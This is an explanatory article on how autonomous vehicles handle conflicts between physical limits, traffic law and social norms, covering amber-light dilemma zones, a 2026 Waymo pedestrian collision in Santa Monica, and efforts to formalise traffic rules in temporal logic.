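# How autonomous vehicles can obey physics, traffic law and social norms, and which should give way when they conflict

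## What must an autonomous vehicle obey?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is one whose software does all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver supervising. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers. By August 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

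A human driver studies the traffic code for a test and learns the rest on the road, including how long the car takes to stop in the rain, when to edge forward at a junction, and which pedestrian is about to step out. An AV's developer has to put all of this into the software, by writing it down or by training. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), engineers at the AV company nuTonomy, write that the demands on a car come from the vaguely worded rules of the road, the limits of its own equipment, ethics, and the local driving culture. They add that a car often cannot satisfy all the rules at once.

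Most of those demands come from four sources: the laws of motion, traffic law, social norms, and the need to respond to people without knowing what they will do next. These are different kinds of demands, which matters when they conflict.

### Four sources of demands

**The laws of motion.** A car cannot break these, but its software can misjudge them. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets*, write the limits as bounds on what the car can do. Acceleration and braking have a maximum, a_max, and so does the steering angle. The tyres add a further limit, because braking and cornering draw on the same grip. Engineers call it the friction circle:

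√(a² + (v·ω)²) ≤ a_max

Here a is the acceleration or braking, v the speed, and ω the rate at which the car is turning. If the limit is 8 m/s² and a bend uses 6, the car has about 5.3 left for braking. If rain cuts the limit to 5, the car cannot hold that bend at that speed.

The weak point is a_max, because no sign displays it and the car has to estimate it from the weather and the road surface. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, gives human drivers a rule of thumb instead: the usual two-second gap to the vehicle in front at least doubles on a wet road and grows up to tenfold on ice (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*).

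**Traffic law.** A car can break the law, and the law has exceptions. Drivers in Britain must not drive on a pavement, except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency. They must go round the central marking of a mini-roundabout, but The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* exempts large vehicles that are physically incapable of doing so, so here the law gives way to physical limits. The law also varies from place to place, and some of its terms, such as "reasonable consideration", require judgement in each case.

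**Social norms.** A social norm is something road users expect of one another that the law does not state, or states differently. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left across the oncoming lane just as the light goes green, before oncoming traffic starts moving. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a junction with a stop sign on all four roads, where drivers expect a little assertiveness. An AV that never nudges forward there might wait at the line forever, but creeping out too early can be an offence. No authority publishes such norms, and those an AV has learned in one city may not hold in the next.

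**Other people.** The duty to allow for a child standing at the kerb comes from the law and from ordinary care. Under the Highway Code, drivers should anticipate that children who are looking the other way may step out. What the child will do is uncertain, so the car has to estimate it before it can determine which of its options are safe.

Traffic rules help a vehicle estimate what other road users will do. Manas and colleagues explain that prediction software mostly assumes people keep the law, which narrows down what they might do next. Where a sign forbids U-turns, for example, the software can treat a U-turn as very unlikely. The assumption fails when someone runs a stop sign, which is rare and dangerous. In one response that Manas and colleagues describe, Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to identify drivers who are about to break a rule. Approaching a junction too fast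 to stop is a telltale sign.

### From sensor data to a trajectory

The classical design has four stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out in order.

1. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and a velocity, and marks out the drivable road.
2. Prediction software forecasts where the other road users will go over the next several seconds.
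3. The planner produces a trajectory, which is a path together with the speed at each point of it.
4. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

The car repeats the cycle many times a second, so it drives only the first stretch of each trajectory before a newer one replaces it.

Developers have been merging these stages. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to problems in how separate stages connect. A perception module tuned to score well at detecting objects may still miss what the planner needs, and information is lost each time one stage passes its output to the next. In an end-to-end system, the developer trains the whole chain on the quality of the final driving. Many of these systems still output detected objects, maps and forecasts along the way.

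*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large learned model that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, predicts how other road users will behave and generates trajectories. A separate layer on the car then checks those trajectories. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls the contrast between one company with handwritten rules and another with pure AI wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated.

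One way to make a vehicle obey a rule is to treat the rule as a *hard constraint*, a requirement that no permitted trajectory may break. Kochdumper and Bak's method computes every position and speed the car could reach along its lane at each moment. It then removes the space that other road users occupy, plus a minimum distance around them, and every speed above the limit. The remaining positions and speeds form the drivable area. A planner that searches only inside this area cannot produce a speeding trajectory.

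A *soft constraint* is a requirement that the car may break at a cost. To choose among the routes that survive, Kochdumper and Bak add up two penalties:

J = w₁ × (number of lane changes) + w₂ × (average departure from the desired position and speed)

The car takes the route with the lowest J. The developer sets the weights w₁ and w₂, which determine how much delay justifies a lane change. A large enough gain on one term can always outweigh a violation on the other, which is acceptable for comfort but less so for red lights.

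How a developer measures a violation matters as much as the weight they give it. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the penalty is 1 for any speeding and 0 for none, a car that has to exceed the limit incurs the same penalty at 46 km/h as at 90 km/h. They suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the size of the excess, so that a car that must speed does so only briefly and slightly.

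The remaining way to get rules into a planner is through examples. A planner that learns by imitating human drivers will stop at red lights because nearly everyone in its training data did, but it will also copy their rolling stops. Manas and colleagues note that prediction models reproduce the mix of obedience and violation in their data, and the same applies to a planner that copies people. Guan and colleagues describe another weakness of imitation. Once the car strays a little from what an expert would have done, it meets situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors compound. Developers can add rewards and penalties in simulation, as Waymo does, and can then include a penalty for breaking a traffic rule.

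This training doesn't produce a line of code that a developer can identify as the rule, which is the argument for checking the output separately. Waymo's layer compares every proposed trajectory with "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that rivals who rely on a single end-to-end system take on risk, since even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. The layer is itself partly learned, and Waymo's account of it doesn't specify which traffic laws count as hard or what the car does when no trajectory passes.

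### When no trajectory keeps every rule

That last gap can be stated exactly. Call a trajectory *feasible* if the car's engine, brakes, steering and tyre grip can carry it out from its present state. Let F be the set of all feasible trajectories over the next few seconds. Suppose there are n rules, and each has a violation measure r, a number that is zero when a trajectory τ complies fully and grows as it does worse. The trajectories that keep every rule form the set

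C = { τ in F : r₁(τ) = 0, r₂(τ) = 0, …, rₙ(τ) = 0 }

The rules are *incompatible* for that car at that moment when C is empty, even if each rule would be easy to keep alone. F includes collisions, since a car can physically drive into a wall. "Do not hit anything" is therefore one of the rules, and it can be incompatible with the others.

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses a concept closely related to C. It translates traffic rules into formal logic and defines the set of states that the car can reach at each time step while following those rules. If the set is empty at some step, no compliant trajectory reaches that step. Kochdumper and Bak's program similarly stops extending a lane once the lane's drivable area is empty. But their drivable area combines physical limits with traffic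 rules, so one cannot tell from an empty area whether the cause was a physical limit, such as braking capacity, or a rule, such as the speed limit.

Whether C is empty can change over time. Lin and colleagues define "time-to-comply" as the latest moment at which the car can still switch from a planned trajectory that will break a rule to one that keeps it. After that moment, the rules are no longer compatible. The car therefore creates some conflicts itself, and slowing down two seconds earlier would have avoided them.

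The answer also depends on forecasts of where other road users will be. Kochdumper and Bak assume for simplicity that the car knows this. A real car can only predict it, and a driver who cuts in can suddenly leave C empty. A failed search also doesn't prove that C is empty, because some planners try motions at random and may not find a lawful trajectory in the time they have, even if one exists.

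A planner that treats every rule as hard has nothing to return when no plan satisfies all of them, even though the car is still moving. Censi and colleagues therefore drop the notion of an infeasible problem. They argue that the car must pick the least bad outcome even when every outcome is bad, and that it can do so only if somebody has ranked the rules beforehand. They call such a ranked set of rules a rulebook.

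### A blocked lane

A van has stopped to unload in a lane with a solid centre line. An AV comes up behind it. The gap between the van and the line is 2.2 metres, and the AV is 2 metres wide including its mirrors. A cyclist is approaching in the opposite lane, about a metre from the line to keep clear of cars parked on the far side. Several drivers are waiting behind the AV.

| What the AV does | What it keeps | What it breaks |
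|---|---|---|
| Waits until the van leaves | The line; its distance from van and cyclist | The expectations of the drivers behind, and perhaps a rule against holding up traffic |
| Squeezes past inside the line | The line; the queue moves | A safe distance from the van, whose door may open |
| Crosses the line at once | Its distance from the van; the queue moves | The cyclist's priority, and the rule about the line |
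| Lets the cyclist pass, then crosses | Its distance from van and cyclist; the queue moves after a delay | In California, the rule about the line; in Britain, nothing if the road is clear |

Squeezing past within the lane leaves ten centimetres on each side and about 1.1 metres to the cyclist. The Highway Code's guide figure is at least 1.5 metres, and the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives three feet (0.9 metres). The British figure is for overtaking a cyclist, so neither country's figure settles how much room to leave an oncoming one. Crossing the line at once is worse, because passing a metre from the van would put 80 centimetres of the AV over the line and bring it within 20 centimetres of the cyclist. Under the Highway Code, drivers should give way to oncoming vehicles before passing an obstruction, and should not overtake where that would force someone to swerve or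 slow down.

The last row of the table depends on the country. In Britain, a driver may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21460* (2024) allows drivers to cross a double yellow line for left turns at junctions and driveways, for U-turns, and where signs mark out off-centre lanes, but not to pass a stopped van. The state's handbook also allows drivers onto the other side when signs direct them there because their own side is blocked, but delivery drivers rarely put out such signs.

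Waiting is easier to defend legally. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should avoid holding up a long queue, and the California Vehicle Code's *Section 22400* (2024) forbids a stop that blocks the normal movement of traffic. But the California section makes an exception when safety or compliance with the law requires the stop. An AV that waits because it may not cross the line can plausibly claim that exception for as long as the van stays, even if the drivers behind it lose patience.

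So in Britain the rules are compatible here, because the AV can wait for the cyclist and then go round. In California they become incompatible once the developer adds a rule that the car must get past within a set time, such as two minutes. Without that rule, a planner that looks five seconds ahead keeps the car where it is, because staying put breaks no rule in any planning cycle.

Researchers have used simpler versions of this scene. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car approaches a parked vehicle with pedestrians close by. Stopping behind the vehicle satisfied every rule except one, and the car got past only after the lane-keeping rule was partly relaxed. Censi and colleagues compare four trajectories for a car facing an obstacle, with no cyclist: one stops, one passes too close, and two cross the lane boundary. Each breaks at least one of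 their rules. They rank getting past the obstacle above both lane keeping and clearance, so stopping ranks worst, and they deliberately leave open whether the car should pass too close or cross the line.

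## When do the laws of motion and the traffic law conflict?

In the blocked lane, the AV could always wait for the van to leave. But a moving car needs distance to stop, and traffic law sometimes requires it to stop in less distance than it needs.

The distance a car needs has two parts. Let v be its speed, t the reaction time before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration, which for simplicity stays constant. During the reaction time the car covers vt. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/2a. The stopping distance is

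d = vt + v²/2a

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or 45 mph), with a one-second reaction time and braking at 3 m/s², needs 20 + 66.7 = 86.7 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs 26.7 metres, less than a third as much, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

### The amber light

Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), researchers at General Motors, applied this formula to traffic lights in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*. They asked whether a driver obeying the speed limit can be too close to a junction to stop when the light turns amber, but too far away to cross before it turns red.

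If the car above is travelling at the speed limit of 20 m/s when a 4-second amber begins, it covers 80 metres before the light turns red. The junction and the car's length add up to 20 metres, so the car clears the junction in time only if it was within 60 metres of the stop line when the amber began. It can stop at the line only if it was at least 86.7 metres away. Between those distances it can do neither, and Gazis and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

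A car 70 metres away is in that zone. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops 16.7 metres past the line. If it carries on at the same speed, its rear bumper leaves the junction half a second into the red. To clear the junction in time, it would have to reach 26.7 m/s, far above the limit. It could have kept every rule only by acting before the light changed.

The zone disappears if the amber is long enough for a car at the stopping distance to drive through instead. With W for the width of the junction plus the length of the car, the shortest such amber is

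τ = t + v/2a + W/v = 1 + 3.33 + 1 = 5.33 seconds

If the law requires only that the car enter the junction before red, the last term no longer applies, and an amber of 4.33 seconds is long enough. The 4-second amber then leaves a zone 6.7 metres long, which the car crosses in a third of a second.

Gazis and colleagues timed amber lights at junctions around Detroit, and most were too short by their formula. On one 45 mph stretch of Woodward Avenue the amber lasted 3.44 seconds, but even a driver who reacted quickly and braked very hard would have needed 4.25. They had also heard of a driver in California who got a ticket at a junction where the amber lasted about 1.5 seconds.

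How much of this conflict is due to physics depends on the braking rate, a. The 3 m/s² figure is a limit of comfort and ordinary caution. On a dry road a car can brake at about 8 m/s², which would stop this one in 45 metres and eliminate the dilemma zone. From 70 metres away, 4 m/s² is enough. So in good weather an AV in the dilemma zone can usually obey the light, but braking harder jolts its passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react. Even at 3 m/s², the zone shrinks from 26.7 metres to 10.7 if the software begins braking after 0.2 seconds instead of one.

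The laws of motion and the traffic law do conflict on ice. If the tyres allow a deceleration of only 2 m/s², braking alone takes 100 metres, and neither the driver nor the software can shorten that distance.

In *People v. Ausen* (Schauer, 1940), a California court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles streetcar driver who had entered a junction against a "Stop" signal. The lights had changed from "Go" to "Stop" with no amber between. The statute had an exception for emergencies, and the court held that the driver was entitled to show that stopping had been physically impossible. He still had to have been travelling at a lawful speed and to have made a genuine effort to comply.

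### How signal timing has changed

The formula became the basis of American practice. Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues (2023) trace its history in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study*, written for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body, put the formula in its handbook in 1965 and added the effect of hills in 1982. In 1985 it split the formula in two, so the amber now covers t + v/2a, and a separate period when all directions have a red light covers the time to clear the junction.

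That split fits the law in most of the United States. Cesme and colleagues count 39 states where drivers may enter at any time during the amber and finish crossing on red. Ten more allow this only if the driver cannot stop safely. Only West Virginia also requires the car to be clear before the red, which is the case that needs 5.33 seconds. An AV may therefore have to stop at an amber in one state that it could lawfully drive through in another.

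The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Vehicle Change and Clearance Intervals* (2024) apply the formula with a one-second reaction time and braking at 10 ft/s², or about 3 m/s². For a car approaching at 45 mph, they give 4.4 seconds of amber on level ground and 5.1 on a 6% downhill slope, followed by at least a second of all-red. Where engineers have no measured speeds, they add 7 mph to the posted limit for traffic going straight. An amber timed for the limit itself would still leave a dilemma zone for anyone driving faster.

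The United States still has no national standard for calculating how long an amber light should last, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Intersection Safety and Capacity Relevant to Signal Timing* (2025). ITE's 2020 revision of the formula allows for cars that slow down to turn, but for fast turning traffic it can produce ambers longer than the six-second maximum in the federal signal manual. Some evidence also conflicts with the formula's assumptions about how people drive. In one study that Cesme and colleagues review, 95% of the drivers who went through reached the line within about 4.5 seconds of the amber starting, whatever their speed, which would favour using the same amber length everywhere.

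FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals* warns that drivers may start to treat a very long amber as extra green time. It also reports that well-timed ambers cut red-light running by 36–50%.

### A child steps out in Santa Monica

A car may also have to stop without the warning a traffic light gives. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo writes in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries.

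Two federal agencies are investigating, and their early accounts of her movements differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened its case five days later with an *ODI Resume* (2026), which says the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board had video from the school and from the car. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, went towards the front of the car, and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. A double-parked SUV mainly blocks the view, but children may also get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time, which gives an approaching driver more reason to slow down.

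If the car braked steadily at 8 m/s², it would have needed roughly 3.6 metres to stop from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph. It would therefore have been less than half a metre short of stopping when it reached the child. The table shows what would have happened at other approach speeds if braking had begun the same 3.2 metres from the child.

| Approach speed | Braking distance at 8 m/s² | Speed on reaching the child |
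|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.2 m | Stops short |
| 15 mph | 2.8 m | Stops short |
| 17 mph | 3.6 m | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 5.0 m | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 7.8 m | 19 mph |

The last two rows somewhat favour the faster cars because they leave out the extra distance those cars would have travelled before their brakes took hold. The speed below which a car would have stopped in time doesn't depend on the assumed deceleration of 8 m/s². Braking at the same rate over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the initial speed. Here that amount is 17² − 6² = 253, the square of 15.9, so any car doing less than about 16 mph would have stopped in time, provided the child appeared at the same distance.

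The outcome therefore depended on the car's approach speed, which the law limited but did not fix. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. A car approaching at 25 mph would have hit the child at 19 mph or more, while one approaching at 15 mph would not have reached her. The local outlet Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding in the 15 mph zone moments earlier. It may have been, but a car that left that zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in the space available with mild acceleration.

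Waymo calculates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with 6 mph for its car. With equal braking, that gap corresponds to the human starting to brake about two metres, or a quarter of a second, later. Software plausibly reacts that much faster. The energy of an impact is proportional to the square of the speed, so Waymo's car had shed about 88% of its energy before contact, while the modelled human's car would have shed about 32%.

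However, the comparison puts the human in the same place at the same 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going slower. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's cars that uses a model of this kind, separates avoiding a conflict from responding once in one, and examines only the response. Waymo has since built a model that can cover both, which it describes in *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance* (2026) as a simulated driver who anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. The 14 mph figure came from the older model (*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*, 2026). NHTSA is investigating the wider question of whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Both investigations were still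 open in June 2026.

### When a collision can no longer be avoided

When the girl came into view, the robotaxi may already have been unable to avoid hitting her. A car is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state when every trajectory it could follow from its current position and speed ends in a collision.

For a car that can only brake, a collision becomes unavoidable once the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. A car that can also steer may still be able to swerve. Moving sideways by a distance y at a sideways acceleration a takes √(2y/a) seconds, so a swerve of 2 metres at 8 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds. At 17 mph the car covers 5.4 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop, so swerving doesn't help. At 45 mph (20 m/s) the swerve takes 14 metres and braking takes 25. The two distances are equal at about 25 mph (11 m/s). A real swerve takes longer than this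 calculation suggests, because steering takes time to build up. Still, the legal problem changes with speed, because on a fast road the only way to avoid a collision may be to cross a solid line.

Whether a collision is inevitable also depends on what the other person does. A child who sees the car may stop or jump back, but the planner cannot count on either.

How a planner measures violations still matters once a collision is certain, as it does for speeding. If it scores every collision as 1, braking can't improve the score. Scoring collisions by their energy makes the planner brake as hard as it can, which may leave the person in front of the car with bruises instead of a broken leg.

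### How much grip is there?

All these calculations assume that the braking deceleration, a, is known. In rain it may fall from 8 m/s² to 5, and worn tyres clear less water, so a car that brakes well on a dry road may brake poorly on a wet one. On a flooded street, the depth of the water is also unknown.

Suppose an AV travelling at 20 m/s expects to brake at 8 m/s² and plans to stop 25 metres after it starts braking. If the road surface allows only 5 m/s², the planned stop is physically impossible, and the AV will still be moving at about 12 m/s (44 km/h) when it reaches that point.

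Ordinary driving reveals little about how hard the tyres can brake the car. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² shows only that they can provide at least that much deceleration, and the car finds the maximum by reaching it. A cautious developer would therefore have the car choose its speed as if grip were at the low end of the plausible range. In an emergency, however, the car should brake as hard as the available grip allows, because a planner that treats a low estimate such as 5 m/s² as a hard limit may calculate that the car cannot stop for a child when it could.

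### What slowing down or changing the road can fix

Most dilemma zones come from bad signal timing, and a city can remove them by retiming its signals. *A review of the yellow interval dilemma* (Liu, Herman and Gazis, 1996) confirmed that the 1960 formula can remove the zone for a car approaching at the speed limit. Where the law lets cars enter throughout the amber, an AV can also avoid the dilemma zone at the 4-second light on its own, by approaching at 18 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

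Where a car must clear the intersection before red, a lower steady speed is not enough, because a slow car takes longer to cross. Gazis and colleagues show that if the amber is shorter than t + √(2W/a), here 4.65 seconds, every steady speed leaves a zone where the car can neither stop in time nor clear before red. An AV could still approach at 11 m/s and accelerate if the light changed while it was in that zone, but adding 1.33 seconds of amber would be simpler.

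Ice brings back the dilemma zone even at a well-timed light, because the timing assumes that cars can brake at about 3 m/s². If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², a car approaching a light with Colorado's 4.4-second yellow has to slow to 13.6 m/s to avoid the zone. But slowing for every green light that might change would delay traffic. Schauer thought that if drivers had to be able to stop at any change of signal, traffic would be reduced to "spasmodic drippings".

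Outside a school, the city could lengthen the 15 mph zone or move the drop-off away from the traffic lane. An AV can slow down without waiting for either change. But if a child appears one metre ahead, a car with a 0.2-second reaction time and 8 m/s² of braking can stop in time only if it is travelling at 6 mph or less. Few passengers or other drivers would accept that speed past every parked car, so some risk of an unavoidable collision remains wherever cars pass close to places that may hide people.

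Slowing down does not protect an AV from a lorry that runs a red light. The AV may then have to choose between being hit and crossing a solid line, even though none of its earlier decisions caused the conflict.

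## Can traffic law be written as rules a machine can follow?

Traffic codes often don't define violations precisely enough for software to measure them. For example, a code may prohibit crossing a solid line without specifying whether a tyre has to cross it or an overhanging mirror is enough. Human drivers seldom wonder about this, but a planner can't weigh crossing the line against being hit by a lorry without a definition of crossing.

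### What Dutch traffic law asks of a computer

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, examined Dutch traffic law to find what would be difficult for a computer. Much of it is easier to program than other areas of law because the rules are concrete, rarely change, and hardly ever depend on what a driver was thinking. But Prakken found four difficulties.

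| Difficulty | Dutch provision | What the software must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Drivers keep right as much as possible (Article 3), but need not in a motorway traffic jam (Article 13) | Whether slow traffic amounts to a jam |
| Conflicts between rules | Drivers must not block a junction (Article 14), but must obey a police officer who tells them to stop there (Article 82) | Which rule prevails |
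| Open texture | Drivers must stop at amber unless they are too close for stopping to be reasonably possible (Article 68) | How hard a car has to brake before stopping becomes unreasonable |
| Common sense | Road users must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession (Article 16) | Which cars belong to the procession |

In law, a word such as "reasonably" has open texture, meaning that applying it to a new case needs judgement. That judgement matters a good deal at an amber light, because a car that the law expects to brake at 3 m/s² may drive through from distances at which it would have to stop if the law expected 8 m/s².

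Dutch traffic law includes ways to resolve most conflicts between its rules. Police officers' directions override signs and rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest of several speed limits applies. In 2002 the Supreme Court resolved a conflict the text did not address, holding that a driver making a special manoeuvre, such as reversing or pulling out, must give way regardless of the other priority rules. Prakken regards the logic of such conflicts as essentially solved. A programmer can rank the rules or write each exception into the rule it limits, as in "keep right unless there is a motorway jam or an officer directs otherwise".

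Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is harder to write as a rule for a machine. It forbids anyone to cause danger or impede traffic, so it acts as an unwritten exception to every more specific rule. Prakken illustrates how a car can break such a rule with a case from California, where police stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car at 25 mph for safety, but the police held that it was breaking the state's rule against blocking traffic.

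Prakken compares three ways to make a car comply with traffic law. The first, which he calls regimentation, is to design the car so that it cannot break the law and to check the design in advance against a formal model of the law. This gives the strongest guarantee, but nobody can foresee every situation the car will meet. The second is to have the car reason about the law as it drives. Logic can handle exceptions and conflicts, but it doesn't define "causing danger", and Prakken finds the Dutch court decisions too few and too inconsistent to settle what the phrase means. The third is to train the car on a wide range of situations and test the result, which may be more realistic but doesn't guarantee compliance.

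Prakken argues that all three need a formal version of the law. Whether a manoeuvre is lawful depends on how several articles interact, so an engineer cannot check it against one article at a time. Even a developer who relies on training needs to know which behaviour to count as lawful in tests. For open-textured words, he suggests that the developer need not capture the full legal meaning, only adopt a policy that complies with it.

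### A following distance in temporal logic

Germany's Road Traffic Regulation requires drivers "generally" to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop behind it, even if it brakes suddenly. Several research groups have expressed this rule mathematically, which takes four steps.

1. **Choose the predicates.** A predicate is a statement that is true or false at each moment. *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking driving decisions that a language model proposes, uses two for this rule: precedes(lead, ego) and keeps_safe_distance(ego, lead). "Ego" is the engineers' name for the car under control.

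2. **Define them in measurable terms.** The ego car keeps a safe distance if the gap exceeds a threshold, d_safe. While stopping, the ego car covers vt + v²/2a, as in the amber-light calculation. The lead car, travelling at v_L and braking at a_L, covers v_L²/2a_L. To stop behind it, the ego car needs a gap of at least

   d_safe = vt + v²/2a − v_L²/2a_L

3. **Add time.** Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). The rule becomes

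   G( precedes(lead, ego) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, lead) )

In words, whenever a vehicle is ahead, the ego car keeps a safe distance from it. "Until" is useful for other rules, such as staying out of a junction until the light is green.

4. **Measure the violation.** A variant called signal temporal logic returns a number as well as true or false, as Manas and colleagues explain. Here the number is the smallest value of (gap − d_safe) along the trajectory. A result of −4 means that at the worst moment the car was four metres too close.

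The formula in step 3 is too strict because the ego car breaks the rule as soon as another driver cuts in, even though the ego car isn't at fault. A fair rule would give it a few seconds to restore the gap. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into logic, points out that basic temporal logic can't express durations. It uses a version called metric temporal logic, which can, but the developer still has to choose the number of seconds.

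The formula in step 2 has a subtler flaw, because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the lead car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With no reaction time, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. But the ego car gains 12.5 metres on the lead car before their speeds match, so it would hit the lead car while both were still moving.

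Such mistakes are a reason to have a computer check the mathematics. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, used Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, to get from abstract rules to conditions on position, speed and acceleration. They then generated code from the result that monitors whether a vehicle complies. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Rizaldi and Althoff also proved their safe-distance predicate correct. A proof of this kind shows that the car won't hit the one in front if the assumed brakes and reaction time are right. It can't show that a court would assume the same values, and the values make a large difference:

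| Assumptions, with both cars at 30 m/s (67 mph) | Gap required |
|---|---|
| Both brake at 8 m/s²; the ego car reacts in 0.2 seconds | 6 m |
| Both brake at 8 m/s²; the ego car reacts in 1 second | 30 m |
| The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car, on worn tyres, at 5; the ego car reacts in 1 second | 64 m |

The translation has also dropped the word "generally". A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles this by writing the rule twice. The first version reports only clear violations, and it assumes that the rule applies if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. The second reports only clear compliance. If the table covered every plausible assumption, a gap under 6 metres would be a clear violation and one over 64 metres would be clear compliance. In between, the software would report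 that it can't tell, an uncertainty that a single threshold would hide.

American law is vaguer. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model statute on which many states have based their own, forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed, the traffic and the state of the road. The German rule at least specifies the purpose of the distance, whereas a developer working under the American rule has to choose the test as well as its values. At 30 m/s, the stopping formula gives a distance of 30 metres, assuming equal brakes and a one-second reaction time. The Highway Code recommends a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at that speed, so an AV following at 45 metres would pass the first test and fail the second.

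Statutes alone aren't detailed enough to translate into rules a machine can follow. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues also drew on court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). Members of the same group later formalized rules for junctions, with and without traffic lights, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022).

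### Two teams, two Nevada rules

If a rule needs this much interpretation, two competent teams may interpret it differently. An experiment published in 2022 tested this. One team came from Motional, which runs an AV service in Nevada and develops the rulebook method. The other came from Kontrol, which makes software that checks whether vehicles obey traffic law. They agreed on a template covering each rule's purpose, the conditions under which it applies, and a logical statement of what counts as a violation. Each team then separately formalised the same two Nevada rules, one on yielding at junctions and one on turn signals.

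The teams chose the signalling rule because it looked clear-cut. A driver must signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet (30 metres) before a turn in a business or residential district, and for at least 300 feet (91 metres) elsewhere. Motional looked for the rule's purpose and wrote a version that was broader and stricter than the text. Kontrol kept as close to the text as possible and assumed that other sections of the law covered anything it left out. For example, the statute sets no maximum signalling distance. Motional took one from other sources and Kontrol set none, so a car that signals for miles before turning would pass Kontrol's version and fail Motional's.

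They also differed because they were meant for different uses. Kontrol wanted rules that could run on a moving car, where the checking software often has only a short piece of the trajectory. At 45 mph a car takes about 4.5 seconds to cover 300 feet, so when the turn begins, the software may no longer have the data showing when the turn signal came on. The same check is easy with a recording of the whole drive.

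The exercise also turned up situations in which nobody could comply. A driver who turns onto a short block and wants to turn off again within 100 feet can't signal for long enough. Another Nevada rule forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. Outside built-up areas, where drivers must signal for 300 feet, a driver can satisfy both rules by turning the indicator on well before the turn lane and leaving it on. The rules conflict only if the formal version treats entering the lane and turning out of it as separate manoeuvres, each with its own signal.

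Yielding was harder to write as a rule because the statute doesn't define it. A formal version has to specify who has priority when two cars arrive together or at very different speeds, and how much of the junction the yielding car must leave free. On a strict reading, the yielding car must stay out of the whole junction until the other car has left, while a lenient reading protects only the area where their paths cross. Checking compliance may also require a forecast of the other car's path, and companies forecast in different ways. The same manoeuvre can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on which version is used.

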